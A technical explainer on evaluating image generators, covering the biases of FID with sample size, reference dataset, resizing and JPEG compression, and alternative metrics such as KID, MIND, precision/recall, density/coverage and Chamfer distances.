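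Using more images does not help FID distinguish between sets whose features have the same mean and covariance. In another experiment, Chen built an artificial set of features with the same mean and covariance as real CIFAR-10 features, but in two separate clusters. With 25,000 samples on each side, the artificial set scored 2.00, while real images compared with other real images scored 1.99.

An ordinary generator is unlikely to accidentally produce meaningless images whose moments match the reference set's; Chen had to optimise for that result. The risk is greater when a training method optimises the score directly, as Yang and colleagues' method did.

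Luzi and colleagues describe the features more closely by fitting a mixture of several Gaussians to each set, 15 for Inception-v3, and computing a restricted version of the 2-Wasserstein distance between the mixtures. With a single Gaussian, their score is the same as FID. The extra computation takes about two minutes. A mixture can follow long tails and separate clusters that one Gaussian smooths over, but the evaluator has to choose the number of Gaussians, and the result is not comparable with a published FID.

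### The 2017 tests on damaged photographs

Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. They computed the reference mean and covariance from the whole dataset. Then they drew 50,000 of the same photographs at random, damaged them in one of six ways, and measured FID at four levels of damage, the first of which was no damage.

| Disturbance | What they did to the photographs | Levels |
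|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Blended each one with random noise | 0, 25, 50 and 75% noise |
| Gaussian blur | Smoothed each one | Blur width 0, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Black rectangles | Covered five random places | Rectangle size 0, 25, 50 and 75% of image size |
| Swirl | Twisted the area around the centre | Strength 0, 1, 2 and 4 |
| Salt and pepper noise | Turned random pixels black or white | 0, 10, 20 and 30% of pixels |
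| ImageNet contamination | Replaced some faces with ImageNet photographs | 0, 25, 50 and 75% of images |

In all six tests, FID rose with every step. For comparison, the researchers subtracted the Inception Score from its highest possible value to get a distance that should also have risen as the images got worse. This distance fluctuated in some tests, stayed flat in others, and in the worst case fell, which means that the Inception Score rated the more damaged photographs as better.

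The ImageNet contamination is the most instructive of the six because it shows that even flawless photographs can get a poor FID against the wrong reference. The added images were real photographs, but FID rose because subjects such as container ships don't belong in a dataset of celebrity faces. The Inception Score can improve in the same situation, since ImageNet photographs cover more classes than faces do and are easier for Inception-v3 to classify.

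The tests were a fair but limited demonstration of what FID adds. CelebA was a hard setting for the Inception Score because faces are not an ImageNet class. The tests also applied the same kind of damage to every photograph in a set and judged the scores against the level of damage. A generator's mistakes vary more from image to image. It may give one person six fingers, distort another's ear, and draw a third without errors.

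In 2026, Gallegati and colleagues ran a similar test in which annotators rated damaged images against the originals on a scale from 1 to 5, using five datasets and six kinds of damage at five levels. FID ranked the conditions much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.847 (1 would mean the same order). The researchers then computed FID between real COCO photographs and groups of images from AGIQA-3K, a collection of 2,982 images from ten generators with human quality ratings. The correlation fell to 0.371, and the sample was too small to rule out a correlation of zero.

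Some of that drop may come from the setup. Splitting 2,982 images by generator and by rating leaves far fewer than 50,000 in each group, and not all the generators were meant to imitate COCO. But scores built on newer networks had higher correlations on the same groups, between 0.63 and 0.71. The 2017 result that FID orders levels of damage correctly still holds, but it is poor evidence that FID orders today's generators correctly.

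### A distance between two sets

FID scores a set of images and cannot score a single image. A covariance describes how images differ from each other, so one image has none, and the usual estimate would divide by zero. Setting the covariance to zero would let the formula run, but the score would not be useful. It would equal the squared distance from the image's features to the reference mean, plus the total variance of the reference dataset, which is the same for every image. The best-scoring image would therefore be the one whose features were closest to the average of all the reference images. If the reference dataset covers the 1,000 ImageNet classes, that average mixes features of dogs, ships, toasters and other unrelated objects, and no photograph resembles it.

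The pairing behind the 2-Wasserstein distance doesn't give ratings for individual images. It pairs points of two fitted Gaussians, not the images themselves, so no generated image has a particular real photograph it should match.

FID can therefore get worse even as individual images get better. Lee and Kim generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 15 to 50 steps. More steps make the computation of each image more accurate, and the average ImageReward, which scores how much people would like a single image, rose. FID against COCO also rose, which is worse. About two thirds of that rise lay along the direction from cluttered scenes to single subjects. With more steps the model produced cleaner, simpler pictures, while COCO has many crowded kitchens and busy streets.

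## Choosing the reference dataset, sample count and image processing for FID

To compute FID, an evaluator has to choose the real images, the number of generated images, the software that resizes them, the file format and the version of the model to score. Most of these choices can change FID by more than the gap between two competing models. With COCO as the reference dataset, more sampling steps worsened Stable Diffusion 1.5's FID, but when Lee and Kim used photographs of faces instead, more steps improved it.

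### Training images, validation images and captioned photographs

The reference for an ImageNet model can be the training images or the validation images. Both come from the same source, so their features have similar means and covariances, but FIDs computed against them are not interchangeable. The statistics of the 50,000 validation images contain more sampling error than those of the 1.2 million training images, and that error raises FID. With a training reference, a model can also lower its FID by reproducing images it was trained on. Switching to validation images hardly helps, because copies of training images have much the same feature statistics as the validation images.

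COCO is a common reference for text-to-image models. The model generates one image for each caption, and the photographs paired with those captions are the reference dataset. Lee and Kim used 30,000 captioned images from COCO's 2014 validation split. Replacing COCO with another captioned dataset changes the generated images as well as the real ones, because the prompts change.

FIDs computed against different reference datasets aren't directly comparable. FID adds up squared differences between features, so it depends on how much the reference features vary, how many reference images there are, and how hard their subject matter is to generate. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, scored versions of StyleGAN2, a GAN, on four datasets with the same image processing. They got 2.98 on FFHQ (photographs of faces), 5.13 on cats, 20.16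 on dogs and 65.32 on MetFaces (faces from works of art). The ratio between the dog and FFHQ scores doesn't measure how much worse the dog images were. MetFaces has only 1,336 images, so errors in estimating its mean and covariance probably explain some of the 65.32.

### One generator against six reference datasets

Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, tested how far the reference dataset alone can change the conclusion. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 sampling steps, in increments of 5. For each of six datasets, they generated one image per reference image, using that dataset's prompts and a fixed random seed for each prompt. ImageReward generally rose with the number of steps, but FID did not follow a single pattern.

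| Reference dataset | Contents | FID with more steps | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | Celebrity faces | Improved | 1,220 |
| FFHQ | Faces | Improved | 1,243 |
| MJHQ-30K | Images chosen for their looks | Nearly flat | 1,341 |
| COCO | Captioned everyday scenes | Worsened | 1,337 |
| Flickr30K | Captioned photographs | Worsened | 1,341 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 classes of object | Worsened | 1,431 |

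Effective rank is roughly the number of directions in feature space over which a dataset spreads. Lee and Pak also measured density, which is how close each image's features lie to those of its neighbours. Density accounted for 71% of the variation between datasets in how FID responded to extra steps, and effective rank for 66%.

Six datasets are too few to establish a general rule, and most of the pattern comes from the gap between the two face datasets and the other four. MJHQ-30K is less dense than COCO or ImageNet, so if density alone mattered, its FID should have worsened more than theirs, but it hardly changed. The evidence is stronger for the simpler claim that opposite changes to the same generator can improve FID, depending on whether the reference dataset contains faces or mixed scenes.

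The effect remained when KID replaced the Fréchet distance, and when DINOv2 (a network trained on images without labels) replaced Inception-v3. Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated reference datasets such as FFHQ where possible, and reporting density and effective rank alongside FID when the subject matter is broader. Concentrated references have limited use for text-to-image models, since a dataset of faces can't be used to test whether a model draws kitchens well.

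### Splitting FID into directions

Lee and Kim's directional decomposition explains much of this reversal. For any direction *w* of length 1 in feature space, they measured only the part of the movement from a reference point *x* to its partner *T(x)* that lies along *w*:

$$\mathrm{FD}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(w^{\top}(x - T(x))\right)^2\right]$$

Summed over 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, these values equal the FID exactly. The researchers picked the directions that contributed most to the FID at 50 steps against COCO, kept them fixed, and recomputed each one's contribution at the other seven step counts. They then fitted a line to each direction's contribution against the total FID. The slope is that direction's share of the total change in FID, and the slopes add up to 1.

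The top direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to single subjects, had a slope of 0.66, and the next two had slopes of 0.03 and 0.02. The slopes of the first 440 or so directions add up to 1.62, and the remaining directions, along which FID fell as the steps increased, bring the total down to 1. The top direction therefore accounts for about two thirds of the net change, but about two fifths of what the first 440 added.

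Lee and Kim labeled the top direction by writing descriptions of 24 photographic concepts, each with two opposite ends. For each concept, they used CLIP to find the COCO photographs closest to each end and took the difference between the two groups' average Inception features. A weighted mix of these concept directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the top direction (1 would mean the same direction), and simplicity of composition had by far the largest weight. The simplicity direction alone accounted for 39% of the rise in FID. The label is therefore a reasonable but inexact description of the top direction.

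Between 15 and 50 steps, the generated images' average position on the top direction moved from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations towards the simple end, away from COCO. The images generated for the other five references moved similarly, although the prompts differed. Along each reference's own top direction, this movement was away from COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K and towards the two face datasets. Extra steps also lowered FID a little along many minor directions, by a similar amount for every reference. On MJHQ-30K, this reduction cancelled out the increase in FID along the top direction.

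This matters for work on faster sampling, because researchers often accept a speedup if it doesn't raise FID. With COCO as the reference dataset, simply cutting the number of sampling steps would pass that test while lowering the ImageReward score.

### Why fewer images give a higher FID

Suppose a generator is perfect, so that its features have exactly the same mean and covariance as the reference. The true FID is 0, but the evaluator has to estimate the generator's mean from N images. If feature *j* has variance σ_j², its average over N images misses the true mean by a squared error of σ_j²/N on average. Adding up the errors over all the features gives

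$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat m_g - m_r \rVert^2 = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{N} = \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{N}$$

where Σ is the shared covariance. The errors can't cancel, because each one is squared. If the reference statistics also come from N images, the expected value doubles to 2Tr(Σ)/N.

The covariance term adds much more bias than the mean term because it depends on about two million estimated entries. For example, with 50,000 images, 2,048 independent features of variance 1 and an exact reference, the mean term adds 2,048/50,000, or 0.04, and the covariance term adds about 2,048²/(4 × 50,000), or 21. Inception features vary less and are strongly correlated, so their bias is far smaller than 21, but most of it still comes from the covariance term.

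*Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how the error in an FID estimate depends on the number of features, *d*, and the number of images, *N*, when the features are Gaussian and the reference is known. In the worst case, the bias scales as d²/N, while the random scatter between repeated estimates scales only as √(d/N). An ordinary FID estimate may therefore need a number of images proportional to d², which is about 4.2 million for Inception features, to keep the bias small. Repeated estimates can agree closely and still all be too high. Chong and Forsyth computed FID 50 times for one StyleGAN model, using 50,000 images each time, and got a mean of 4.33 with a standard deviation of only 0.04.

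With 2,048 images or fewer, the estimated covariance has zero variance in some directions. Lee and Kim note that the usual square-root routine can then return imaginary numbers, even though the true root is real.

### Real ImageNet photographs scored as generated images

The bias is easiest to see when real photographs are used in place of generated images. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) drew random subsets of ImageNet's training images and scored them against statistics from the full training set.

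| Real images in the subset | FID | FID × number of images |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.13 | 41,300 |
| 30,000 | 1.37 | 41,100 |
| 50,000 | 0.85 | 42,500 |

The last column is nearly constant, as it would be if FID consisted only of a bias proportional to 1/N. A straight line through the first two results, plotted against 1/N, extrapolates to −0.01 for an infinite sample, so essentially all of the 4.13 is due to sample size.

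Vashist and colleagues conclude that a low FID is not enough evidence that a model has learned the full distribution. A model that had stored 50,000 random training photographs and returned each one once would have an FID of 0.85. A model that had stored only 10,000, less than 1% of the training set, and returned each one five times would score about 4.13, since repeating a set leaves its mean and covariance essentially unchanged. Vashist and colleagues point out that readers would normally take such scores as very strong results. To detect copying, an evaluator has to compare individual generated images with the training images closest to them.

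### Extrapolating FID to an infinite sample

The bias depends on the generator, as with the Inception Score, so using the same number of images for each model does not make a comparison fair. Chong and Forsyth plotted FID against 1/N for several models and got nearly straight lines with very different slopes. They also trained two GANs with the same architecture. The first had the better FID at one sample size, the two tied at another, and the second was better at a third. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, 2024) also reports inconsistent results when the sample size varies.

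FID can rank two distributions in the wrong order even when it is computed from the usual 50,000 images. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with exactly Gaussian features in which this happens consistently. The paper also shows that no estimator of FID is unbiased for every distribution at a fixed sample size.

Chong and Forsyth's remedy, FID∞, is the extrapolation they also use for the Inception Score. For FID, it has four steps:

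1. Generate 50,000 images and extract their Inception features.
2. Choose 15 sample sizes at equal intervals from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. For each size, shuffle the features, take that many and compute FID against the fixed reference statistics.
4. Fit a straight line to the 15 scores against 1/N and read off its value at 1/N = 0.

The FID of an infinite sample can't be measured directly, so "Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and Where to Find Them" tests its extrapolation method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID of 100,000. The predictions were accurate over 50 repetitions. Spacing the sample sizes used for the extrapolation equally in N worked better than spacing them equally in 1/N, which puts most of the points at small, noisy sample sizes. The predictions also varied less when the generator's random inputs came from a Sobol sequence, which covers the input space more evenly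 than independent random draws.

A simpler version needs only two scores. The evaluator splits the images into one third and two thirds, computes FID on each part, and subtracts the smaller part's score from twice the larger part's. This cancels the 1/N bias, whatever its size. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) avoids subsets by estimating the bias from the features and subtracting it from the ordinary FID.

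These corrections assume that the bias is close to proportional to 1/N, which is less accurate for small samples. Chen and colleagues therefore also fitted the 1/N² part and gave more weight to the scores that vary less. They tested several estimators on seven ImageNet generators, using estimates from 300,000 images in place of the true FIDs. In some settings the ordinary FID was still noticeably too high at 300,000 images. Their second-order method with 10,000 images was about as accurate as FID∞ with 50,000. The mathematical guarantees apply only to Gaussian features, but this test used real features.

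Few published FIDs include a correction for bias. A reader can still compare two uncorrected FIDs computed from the same number of images when the gap is large, but a gap of a few tenths may come from a difference in bias.

### KID and MIND as alternatives with smaller samples

KID, which Bińkowski and colleagues introduced, avoids the bias by comparing images in pairs. For two feature vectors *x* and *y*, it uses the similarity

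$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac{x^{\top}y}{2048} + 1\right)^3$$

KID is the average similarity between pairs of generated images, plus the average between pairs of real images, minus twice the average between a generated image and a real one. The calculation excludes pairs of an image with itself, which would raise the within-set averages. This makes the estimate correct on average at any sample size, though a single estimate can be slightly negative when the two sets are very close.

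KID values are much smaller than FIDs, so papers often multiply them by 1,000. Chong and Forsyth suggest that KID did not replace FID because KID estimates vary more from sample to sample. KID is unbiased, but it still depends on the reference, as Lee and Pak's results show.

A 2026 alternative from Google DeepMind, the Monge Inception Distance (MIND), keeps the Inception features but drops both the Gaussian assumption and the covariance matrices. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, compute it in four steps:

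1. Pick a random direction in feature space and project every real and generated feature vector onto it, which leaves one number per image.
2. Sort the real numbers and the generated numbers separately.
3. Pair the smallest with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest and so on, and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat for 100 to 1,000 directions, average the results and multiply by 6,144, which is three times the number of features.

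Sorting gives the exact 2-Wasserstein distance along each direction, so MIND can detect differences between sets whose means and covariances match, which FID cannot.

Berthet and colleagues recommend computing MIND from 5,000 images, compared with the usual 50,000 for FID. In one test on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, they checked how often each score rated a second sample of real images closer to the data than a diffusion model's output. MIND reliably separated the real sample from the generated one with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also better than FID at ordering levels of blur, levels of added squares, and mixtures containing 1% to 10% celebrity faces. Once the features are computed, MIND takes about a hundredth of FID's time and a tenth of its memory.

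These results are good evidence that FID uses samples inefficiently, but weaker evidence that MIND is the best replacement. In a ranking of five training checkpoints of one diffusion model, MIND did about as well as MMD, the family of distances that KID belongs to. MIND still depends on sample size, because two samples from the same distribution almost never sort to identical values. The multiplier of 6,144 brings its values close to typical FIDs on ImageNet, but a MIND of 3 is not equivalent to an FID of 3.

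### Resizing images to 299 by 299 pixels

Software libraries differ in how they shrink images to Inception-v3's input size. Reducing a 1,024-pixel square image to 299 pixels on each side replaces about 12 old pixels with each new one. A good method averages all of them, but a bilinear filter of fixed width uses only the nearest four, so a thin strand of hair may appear, vanish or turn into a jagged line depending on where it falls. This distortion is called aliasing. Parmar and colleagues tested the common libraries and found that Pillow, the standard Python imaging library, widened its filter to suit the reduction, but the default TensorFlow and PyTorch functions used for FID did not.

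To measure the effect, they resized real 1,024-pixel FFHQ photographs in several ways and computed FID between the versions. They then repeated the test with StyleGAN2 images.

| Resizing method | Real photographs against the same photographs resized with Pillow bicubic | StyleGAN2 against real photographs resized with Pillow bicubic | StyleGAN2 against real photographs, both resized with the listed method |
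|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no averaging | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

In the first column of scores, every row compares a set of photographs with itself, so any score above 0 comes from the resizing. The 4.36 for PyTorch is larger than StyleGAN2's FID of 2.98. In the second column, StyleGAN2's FID rises from 2.98 to 7.45. This can happen when a researcher downloads reference statistics that someone else computed and then processes the generated images with a different library.

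Resizing both sets with the same method removes most of the difference, but a poor method then gives a slightly lower FID, because aliasing destroys fine detail in both sets and leaves fewer differences between them. On MetFaces, FID fell from 65.32 with Pillow's bicubic filter to 57.46 with PyTorch's bilinear filter. A lower FID from a cruder resizing method therefore doesn't indicate a better generator.

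Resizing the training images can also affect a model before evaluation. Parmar and colleagues reduced FFHQ from 1,024 to 256 pixels in four ways, trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version, and evaluated every model with the same method. For three of the versions, the average FID was 6.21 with proper filtering, 5.13 with PyTorch's resizing and 4.82 with no filtering. They suggest that the better filter preserves more detail, which makes the dataset harder to imitate. Because the models learned from different images, these scores don't show which one makes the best faces.

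### Saving images as JPEG files

Saving images as JPEGs can raise FID even when they look the same to a person. Parmar and colleagues compared real FFHQ photographs at 256 by 256 pixels with JPEG copies of the same photographs. At Pillow's default quality setting of 75, FID was about 21, while recent methods on FFHQ typically differed by less than 1. The effect was weaker at 512 pixels, probably because shrinking the images to 299 removes some of the traces of compression. Even quality 100 is not lossless, because JPEG still rounds values during compression and stores colour at lower resolution. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers, which every ordinary image file requires, changed FID by less than 0.01.

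Compressing generated images can also improve their FID. The photographs in LSUN Church, a dataset of church exteriors, were saved as JPEGs at quality 75 during collection. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on it and got an FID of 4.00 with uncompressed generated images. When they saved the same images as JPEGs at quality 87, FID fell to 3.48. The model had learned only part of the compression pattern in its training data, and saving its images as JPEGs added more of it.

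Anyone could use this trick to report a 13% better FID without changing the generator. The researchers recommend storing training images as lossless PNG files and resizing with a filter that widens as images shrink. Their package, clean-fid, resizes every set of images the same way and provides precomputed statistics for common datasets. Lee and Kim used its features for their COCO results. A paper that reports FID should name its package, since the same images can score 2.98 with one package and 2.75 with another.

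### Choosing among training snapshots

FID also changes while a model trains, even after the images have stopped visibly improving. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that StyleGAN's FID could often vary by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations. Chong and Forsyth's standard deviation of 0.04 on a score of 4.33 is about 1%, so most of this variation comes from small changes in the model's weights, and little of it from random sampling.

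Developers commonly save snapshots of the model at regular intervals and report the one with the lowest FID. The reported score is accurate for that snapshot, apart from sampling error, but it is weaker evidence about the training method than it appears. Suppose a method's snapshots have an average FID of 5 and are scattered evenly and independently within 14% of that average. The best of ten would have an FID of about 4.4 on average, and the best of fifty about 4.3. A team that compares its own best snapshot with the average or final snapshot of a rival method could report a 10% improvement even if the two methods are equally good.

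The choice of snapshot can also depend on the resizing method. In Parmar and colleagues' tests on a model that turns photographs of horses into zebras, the ranking of snapshots changed with the resizing function, so developers using different libraries could keep different models. For a fair comparison, researchers should save the same number of snapshots for every method, select among them by the same rule, and report the spread over several training runs. When Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 three times on the same images, the standard deviation of FID across runs ranged from 0.09 to 0.23, several times the sampling error that Chong and Forsyth measured for StyleGAN.

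Selecting models by FID also affects the balance between fidelity and diversity in the one developers keep. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that snapshots from a single StyleGAN run differed widely in this balance, and that the more diverse ones tended to have better FID.

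## Computing precision and recall to separate realism from variety

FID can't show whether a model's images are unrealistic or too much alike. Sajjadi and colleagues compared two GANs that generate digits. One made good images of only some digits and the other made poor images of all ten, but both had an FID of 49. They therefore proposed two scores, precision for fidelity and recall for diversity.

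Researchers have since computed the pair in several ways, which can give the same images very different values.

### Precision and recall as a curve

The 2018 method has four steps:

1. Run the real and generated images through Inception-v3 and keep the Inception features.
2. Put both sets together and sort them into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres.
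3. For each cluster ω, work out the share of all real images that landed in it, P(ω), and the share of all generated images, Q(ω).
4. For many values of a positive number λ, compute a precision α and a recall β, and plot the pairs as a curve.

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega} \min\left(\lambda P(\omega),\, Q(\omega)\right) \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega} \min\left(P(\omega),\, \frac{Q(\omega)}{\lambda}\right)$$

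With λ = 1, both formulas take the smaller of the two shares in each cluster and add these up, which gives the overlap between the two sets. Suppose there are two clusters, with the real images split evenly between them and 90% of the generated images in the first. The overlap is 0.5 + 0.1, so precision and recall are both 0.6.

This fault could be a loss of precision, because the generator makes too many images of the first kind, or a loss of recall, because it makes too few of the second. The curve covers every way of dividing the fault between the two. At λ = 1.8, precision is 1 and recall is 0.56, and at λ = 0.2, precision is 0.2 and recall is 1.

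K-means starts from random centres, so Sajjadi and colleagues ran it several times and averaged the curves. To compare many models at once, they reduced each curve to two numbers, F₈ and F₁/₈, using the highest value along the curve of

$$F_b = \frac{(1+b^2)\,p\,r}{b^2 p + r}$$

where *p* is precision and *r* is recall. F₈ gives recall more weight, and F₁/₈ gives precision more. They applied this to 800 models trained on small pictures of clothes. Variational autoencoders, an older kind of generator known for blurry images, generally had lower precision or higher recall than the GANs, as most researchers already believed.

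### Adding and dropping CIFAR-10 classes

To check that the curve separates the two faults, Sajjadi and colleagues used real photographs in place of generated ones. The reference set was the CIFAR-10 test images from the first five classes. They built ten sets from the training images, the first with one class, the second with two, and so on up to all ten.

FID fell until the set held the same five classes as the reference, then rose as extra classes were added. The sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs but very different precision-recall curves, because the first had lost recall and the second had lost precision. The Inception Score mostly kept rising past five classes, because it doesn't use a reference set and so can't penalize classes that the reference lacks.

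This demonstration is fair, but it tests an easy case, because whole classes were missing or added and every image was a real photograph. The method is less reliable when a generator's images are packed closely together. K-means may then give them a cluster with no real images, which lowers precision even if each image looks real. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspected this problem after the 2018 method gave low precision to a model that produced excellent but very similar faces.

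### A ball around every image

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues dropped the clusters and the curve in 2019. Their version gives one precision and one recall, and it is the one most people mean today:

1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, run them through VGG-16, and keep the 4,096 numbers after the second fully connected layer.
2. For each real image, measure the distance from its feature vector to that of every other real image, and find the third nearest.
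3. Draw a ball around the image's feature vector, just large enough to reach that third neighbour. The 50,000 balls together are the estimate of the region that holds real images.
4. Precision is the share of generated images whose feature vectors fall inside at least one of these balls.
5. For recall, draw the balls around the generated images instead, and count the share of real images that fall inside at least one.

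In symbols, with real vectors *r*, generated vectors *g*, *M* generated images, and ρₖ(*r*) for the distance from *r* to its *k*-th nearest real neighbour:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \lVert g_j - r_i \rVert \le \rho_k(r_i) \text{ for at least one } i \,\right]$$

The balls are small where real images are close together and large where they are far apart. A larger *k* makes every ball bigger, so both scores rise until they reach 1. The researchers chose *k* = 3 because it rarely gave scores of 0 or 1 across the datasets and GANs they tried.

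They also repeated the class test with artificial data made of ten bell curves on a plane, five of which the real data covered. When the generator covered three of the five, precision was 1 and recall was 0.6. When it covered all ten, recall was 1 and precision was 0.5.

### Four StyleGAN setups and a truncation sweep

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then compared four versions of StyleGAN trained on FFHQ faces. The versions differed in training time and in truncation, which trades variety for quality much as narrowing the range of random numbers does in BigGAN.

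| Setup | What the images looked like | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good faces, with similar poses, colours and backgrounds | High | Low | Poor |
| B | More varied, slightly worse | Somewhat lower | Higher | About the same as D |
| C | More hats and sunglasses, some distorted faces | Lower | Higher still | Best |
| D | Varied, but nearly all of them broken | Much lower | Still high | About the same as B |

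FID rated B and D almost equally, though it is hard to think of a use for D. The 2018 method did worse, rating B, C and D as nearly perfect and giving A the lowest precision. The researchers picked the setups to illustrate the point and judged the images themselves, so the comparison shows what the scores can distinguish but doesn't measure how well they match people's judgments.

In a second test, they gradually removed the truncation from one StyleGAN model. At full truncation, recall was 0 and precision was high. As they loosened it, recall rose and precision fell, as they expected, whereas the 2018 method showed both rising. They also used a sweep of this kind to find that Inception-v3 can be used in place of VGG-16.

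Precision and recall can also reveal a fault that FID doesn't. BigGAN had very low recall on ImageNet's "lemon" and "broccoli" classes, meaning it missed much of their variety, yet its FID on them was quite good. Lemon images don't vary much in feature space, so missing most of that variation adds little to FID.

### A worked example on a line

In a small example with one number per image and *k* = 1, the real images are at 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the generated images are at 0.5, 1.5, 14 and 15.

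| Real point | Nearest real neighbour | Ball | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 or 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 to 18 | 14 and 15 |

Every generated point is inside a ball around a real point, so precision is 1. For recall, the balls around the generated points run from −0.5 to 1.5, 0.5 to 2.5, 13 to 15 and 14 to 16. They contain the real points 0, 1 and 2 but not 10, so recall is 3/4.

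The perfect precision is misleading. The points at 14 and 15 are far from any real point, and they count as realistic only because the outlier at 10 has a ball of radius 8. Without that outlier, precision would be 1/2.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues knew that sparse regions get large balls, but thought this hardly matters for a large set of images, since few generated ones are likely to land there. They saw a bigger problem when rating a single image. Their realism score divides each real ball's radius by the distance from its centre to the generated image and takes the largest result, so a value of 1 or more means the image is inside a ball. With all the balls included, the point at 14 would score 8/4, or 2. To avoid such high scores in sparse regions, they discard the half of the balls with the largest radii, which lowers the point's score to about 0.08.

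### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a replacement for each score. Density, which replaces precision, counts how many real balls each generated image falls into, adds up the counts, and divides by *k* times the number of generated images:

$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\, \lVert g_j - r_i \rVert \le \rho_k(r_i) \,\right]$$

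Coverage, which replaces recall, is the share of real images whose ball contains at least one generated image. Both scores use only the balls around the *N* real images. This avoids most of the oversized balls, because generated sets tend to contain more outliers than real ones. The balls also need to be computed only once for each reference dataset.

On the line, 0.5 and 1.5 are each in two real balls, and 14 and 15 are each in one. Density is therefore 6/4, or 1.5. Every real ball contains a generated point, so coverage is 1.

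Neither number looks like an improvement here. Density is above 1 although half of the generated points are bad, and coverage counts the real point at 10 as covered although its nearest generated point is 4 away. One reason is that an outlier's ball adds 1/*k* to the count of each image inside it, which is a full point when *k* = 1. With *k* = 2, the points at 14 and 15 would add only 1/2 each and the good ones would add 1.5 and 2, so density would be 1.125, while precision would still be 1.

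Coverage does better than recall when the outlier is a generated image. Swapping the two sets makes 0, 1, 2 and 10 the generated points. Recall is then 1 because the large ball around 10 contains the real points at 14 and 15, while coverage is 1/2, the sensible value.

Naeem and colleagues found the same thing in images. They removed the most unusual images from sets of faces and bedrooms generated by StyleGAN, then added them back. Recall rose by more than 11% on the faces and 15% on the bedrooms, although the added images were mostly distorted. Coverage rose by less than 2%.

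They also raised a more basic problem. When they drew the real and generated sets from the same 64-dimensional bell curve, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, although a perfect generator ought to score 1. Density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97. There is no simple formula for the precision of a perfect generator, but there is one for coverage:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{coverage}] = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{N-i}{M+N-i}$$

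For large sets of equal size, this is close to 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Naeem and colleagues chose *k* = 5 with 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images, which gives 0.969.

Outliers can still inflate density. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, report that an older generator called ResFlow had a density of 2.47 on CIFAR-10, which they traced to unusual images in the real data. Their Clipped Density limits every ball's radius to the median radius and each generated image's contribution to 1. On the line, the ball around 10 shrinks to a radius of 1, the points at 14 and 15 drop out, and the score is 1/2. Dividing this by the score that the real points get against each other, here 3/4, gives 0.67.

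Density and coverage aren't clearly better overall than precision and recall. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, turned known failure cases into simple tests on artificial data, 14 of which check whether a score broadly does its job. Precision and density each passed eight of those 14, while recall and coverage each passed five. Density handled outliers where precision didn't, but in some high-dimensional tests it reached about 200. They conclude that researchers can't use any of these scores to decide whether a model is good, and should take care when using them to compare models.

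### The Chamfer distance paper's objections

Vashist and colleagues argued in November 2026 that the balls themselves are the problem, because they cover a lot of empty space and a point inside one counts in full no matter how far it is from a real image. They supported this with three main experiments.

In one example, the real points are the five corners of a pentagon, and the generated points are the corners of a slightly larger pentagon, turned by 36 degrees, plus one point in the centre. With *k* = 1, precision, recall and coverage are all 1 and density is 2.5. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

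In another test, they damaged 5,000 photographs from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images, by compressing each one with Stable Diffusion's encoder, adding random noise to the compressed version, and decoding it. The clean photographs were the reference, the features came from DINOv2, and *k* was 3. As the noise more than doubled, the damage became easy to see, but precision and recall stayed at 1.00, coverage fell only from 1.00 to 0.99, and density fell from 1.21 to 1.18.

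The remaining experiment used the random subsets of ImageNet training images whose FID fell from 4.13 to 0.85 as subset size grew from 10,000 to 50,000. Recall against a fixed set of 10,000 real images, with Inception features and *k* = 1, stayed flat at 0.52, 0.49 and 0.50. Vashist and colleagues think recall should have risen, because more of those real images have a close match in a larger subset.

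Chamfer-Fidelity and Chamfer-Coverage replace the balls with average distances. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real image, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Lower is better for both, and an evaluator can average over several nearest neighbours instead of one. The name comes from Chamfer distance, a standard way of comparing 3D shapes.

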